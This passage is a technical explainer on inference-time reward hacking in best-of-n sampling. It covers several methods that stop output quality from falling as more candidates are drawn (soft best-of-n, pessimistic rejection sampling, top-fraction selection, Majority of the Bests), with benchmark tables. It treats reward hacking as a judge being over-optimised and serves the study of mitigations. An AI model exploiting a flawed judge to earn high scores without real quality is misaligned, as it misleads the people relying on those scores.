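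Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, also use samples with both judged and true scores. Their program, HedgeTune, searches for the point where true quality peaks. They state that true quality can change direction at most once as n grows. The theorem of Gui and colleagues guarantees this only if quality changes direction at most once along the judge's ranking, so testing several values of n is safer.

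Yano and colleagues try to estimate $n^\star$ without known correct answers. They fit two overlapping normal distributions to the judge's scores, treat the one with the higher mean as the correct candidates, and stop sampling before the estimated $n^\star$. This could fail if the judge prefers a common mistake, because the method would then treat wrong candidates as correct.

### Softer rules than taking the maximum

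A developer can also keep n large and choose less greedily. The table shows the probability of selecting each answer to the train question under four rules.

| Candidate | Score | Best-of-n | Soft best-of-n, λ = 5 | Pessimistic sampling, β = 0.1 | Random choice from the top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leave at 9:05 | 0.7 | 100% | 63% | 75% | 50% |
| C: leave at 9:15 | 0.5 | 0% | 23% | 25% | 50% |
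| B: leave at 9:25 | 0.3 | 0% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| D: it depends | 0.2 | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates, gives each the weight $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is its score, and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. With λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely, and with a very large λ, the method almost always picks the one with the highest score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which introduced the method, uses the opposite convention, so a small λ there means a greedy choice. For a fixed λ, adding candidates brings the distribution of selected outputs closer to the one with the best trade-off between score and KL divergence, so the selection doesn't keep moving towards the extreme top of the ranking.

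The method assumes that differences between scores are meaningful, since doubling all scores has the same effect as doubling λ. A developer also has to choose λ. In experiments by Khalaf and colleagues, choosing the value at which true quality peaked avoided the decline seen with ordinary best-of-n. Halder and Pehlevan likewise find a best setting for a given number of samples.

Pessimistic rejection sampling, from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limits how much more probable any output can become. It has three steps:

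1. Draw n candidates and find the threshold $t$ at which the average of $\max(0,\,(s_i-t)/\beta)$ is 1. For the train question with β = 0.1, $t$ is 0.4.
2. Go through a new set of candidates and accept each with probability $(s_i-t)/(s_{\max}-t)$, or zero if the score is below $t$, where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. If that is 1, the program accepts A with probability 50% and C with probability 17%.
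3. Return the first accepted candidate. If there is none, return one more ordinary sample.

A larger β makes the choice more cautious. The paper proves that, for a fixed β, quality stays above a minimum level however large n becomes. The proof assumes that the judge's scores are numerically close to true quality on ordinary outputs, which is a stronger requirement than ranking those outputs well. The next table gives the change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy from using 8,192 candidates instead of a single answer.

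| Task | Judge | Best-of-n | Pessimistic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GSM8K | ArmoRM | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| MATH | OASST | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| MATH | ArmoRM | +21.7% | +26.7% |

Pessimistic sampling prevented the loss with the weak judge but made little difference in two of the other cases. The comparison also favors pessimistic sampling, because the researchers used its best β but did not tune n for best-of-n.

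Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule that draws many candidates and picks one at random from the highest-scoring fraction. With 64 candidates and a fraction of one-eighth, the program picks one of the top eight. The judge prefers the result to an ordinary output 93% of the time, compared with 89% for the best of eight, but the rule takes eight times as many samples. Drawing more candidates makes the estimate of the top eighth more precise without making the selection stricter. Sriraman and Block prove that the rule is nearly optimal for win rates and that pessimistic sampling can do much worse by that measure. The fraction still needs tuning, and they expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice when n doesn't have to be very large.

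### Voting among the winners

When candidates have short final answers that a program can compare, voting can protect against a single overrated candidate. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, combine voting with best-of-n. Their program draws N candidates and scores them once. It then picks m of them at random, allowing repeats, and records the highest scorer's final answer. After repeating this thousands of times, it returns the answer recorded most often. The repetition takes almost no extra compute because it needs no new candidates or scores.

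Suppose there are eight candidates for the train question. The judge's favorite gives 9:25, the next three give 9:15, and the other four give various other times. Best-of-n returns 9:25, which is too late to catch the train. If the judge instead picks the best from random groups of two, 9:25 wins 23% of the time and 9:15 wins 52%, so the program returns 9:15.

The groups have to be much smaller than the pool. If m equalled N, the judge's top-ranked candidate would be in about 63% of the groups and win all of those, so the method would always pick the same answer as best-of-n. Setting m to about the square root of N worked well. The method also assumes that the correct answer is the most likely winner. If a wrong answer wins more often, voting selects it more reliably.

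Rakhsha and colleagues tested their method on five benchmarks with three models and two judges, and it outperformed best-of-n in 25 of the 30 combinations. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with ArmoRM as the judge and 128 candidates.

| Model | Best-of-n | Majority voting | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 60.7% | 62.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.2% | 52.9% | 56.2% |
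| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.6% | 66.4% | 68.5% |

With Llama, choosing the answer by vote alone was 9 points better than choosing the one the judge scored highest. But combining the judge's scores with the vote gave the best results for all three models.

Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, present a method that first discards answers that occur rarely among the samples and then picks the highest-scoring answer from the rest. They prove that this avoids the decline in true quality at large n, provided that there is a single best answer and the judge scores it nearly correctly. In their experiments on maths problems, the method did better than both best-of-n and majority voting.

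Both methods select only a final answer, but training requires a complete candidate, so a developer could use the highest-scoring candidate that gives the selected answer. However, most prompts in Thought Preference Optimization ask for open-ended text, so the candidates would have no matching answers to count.
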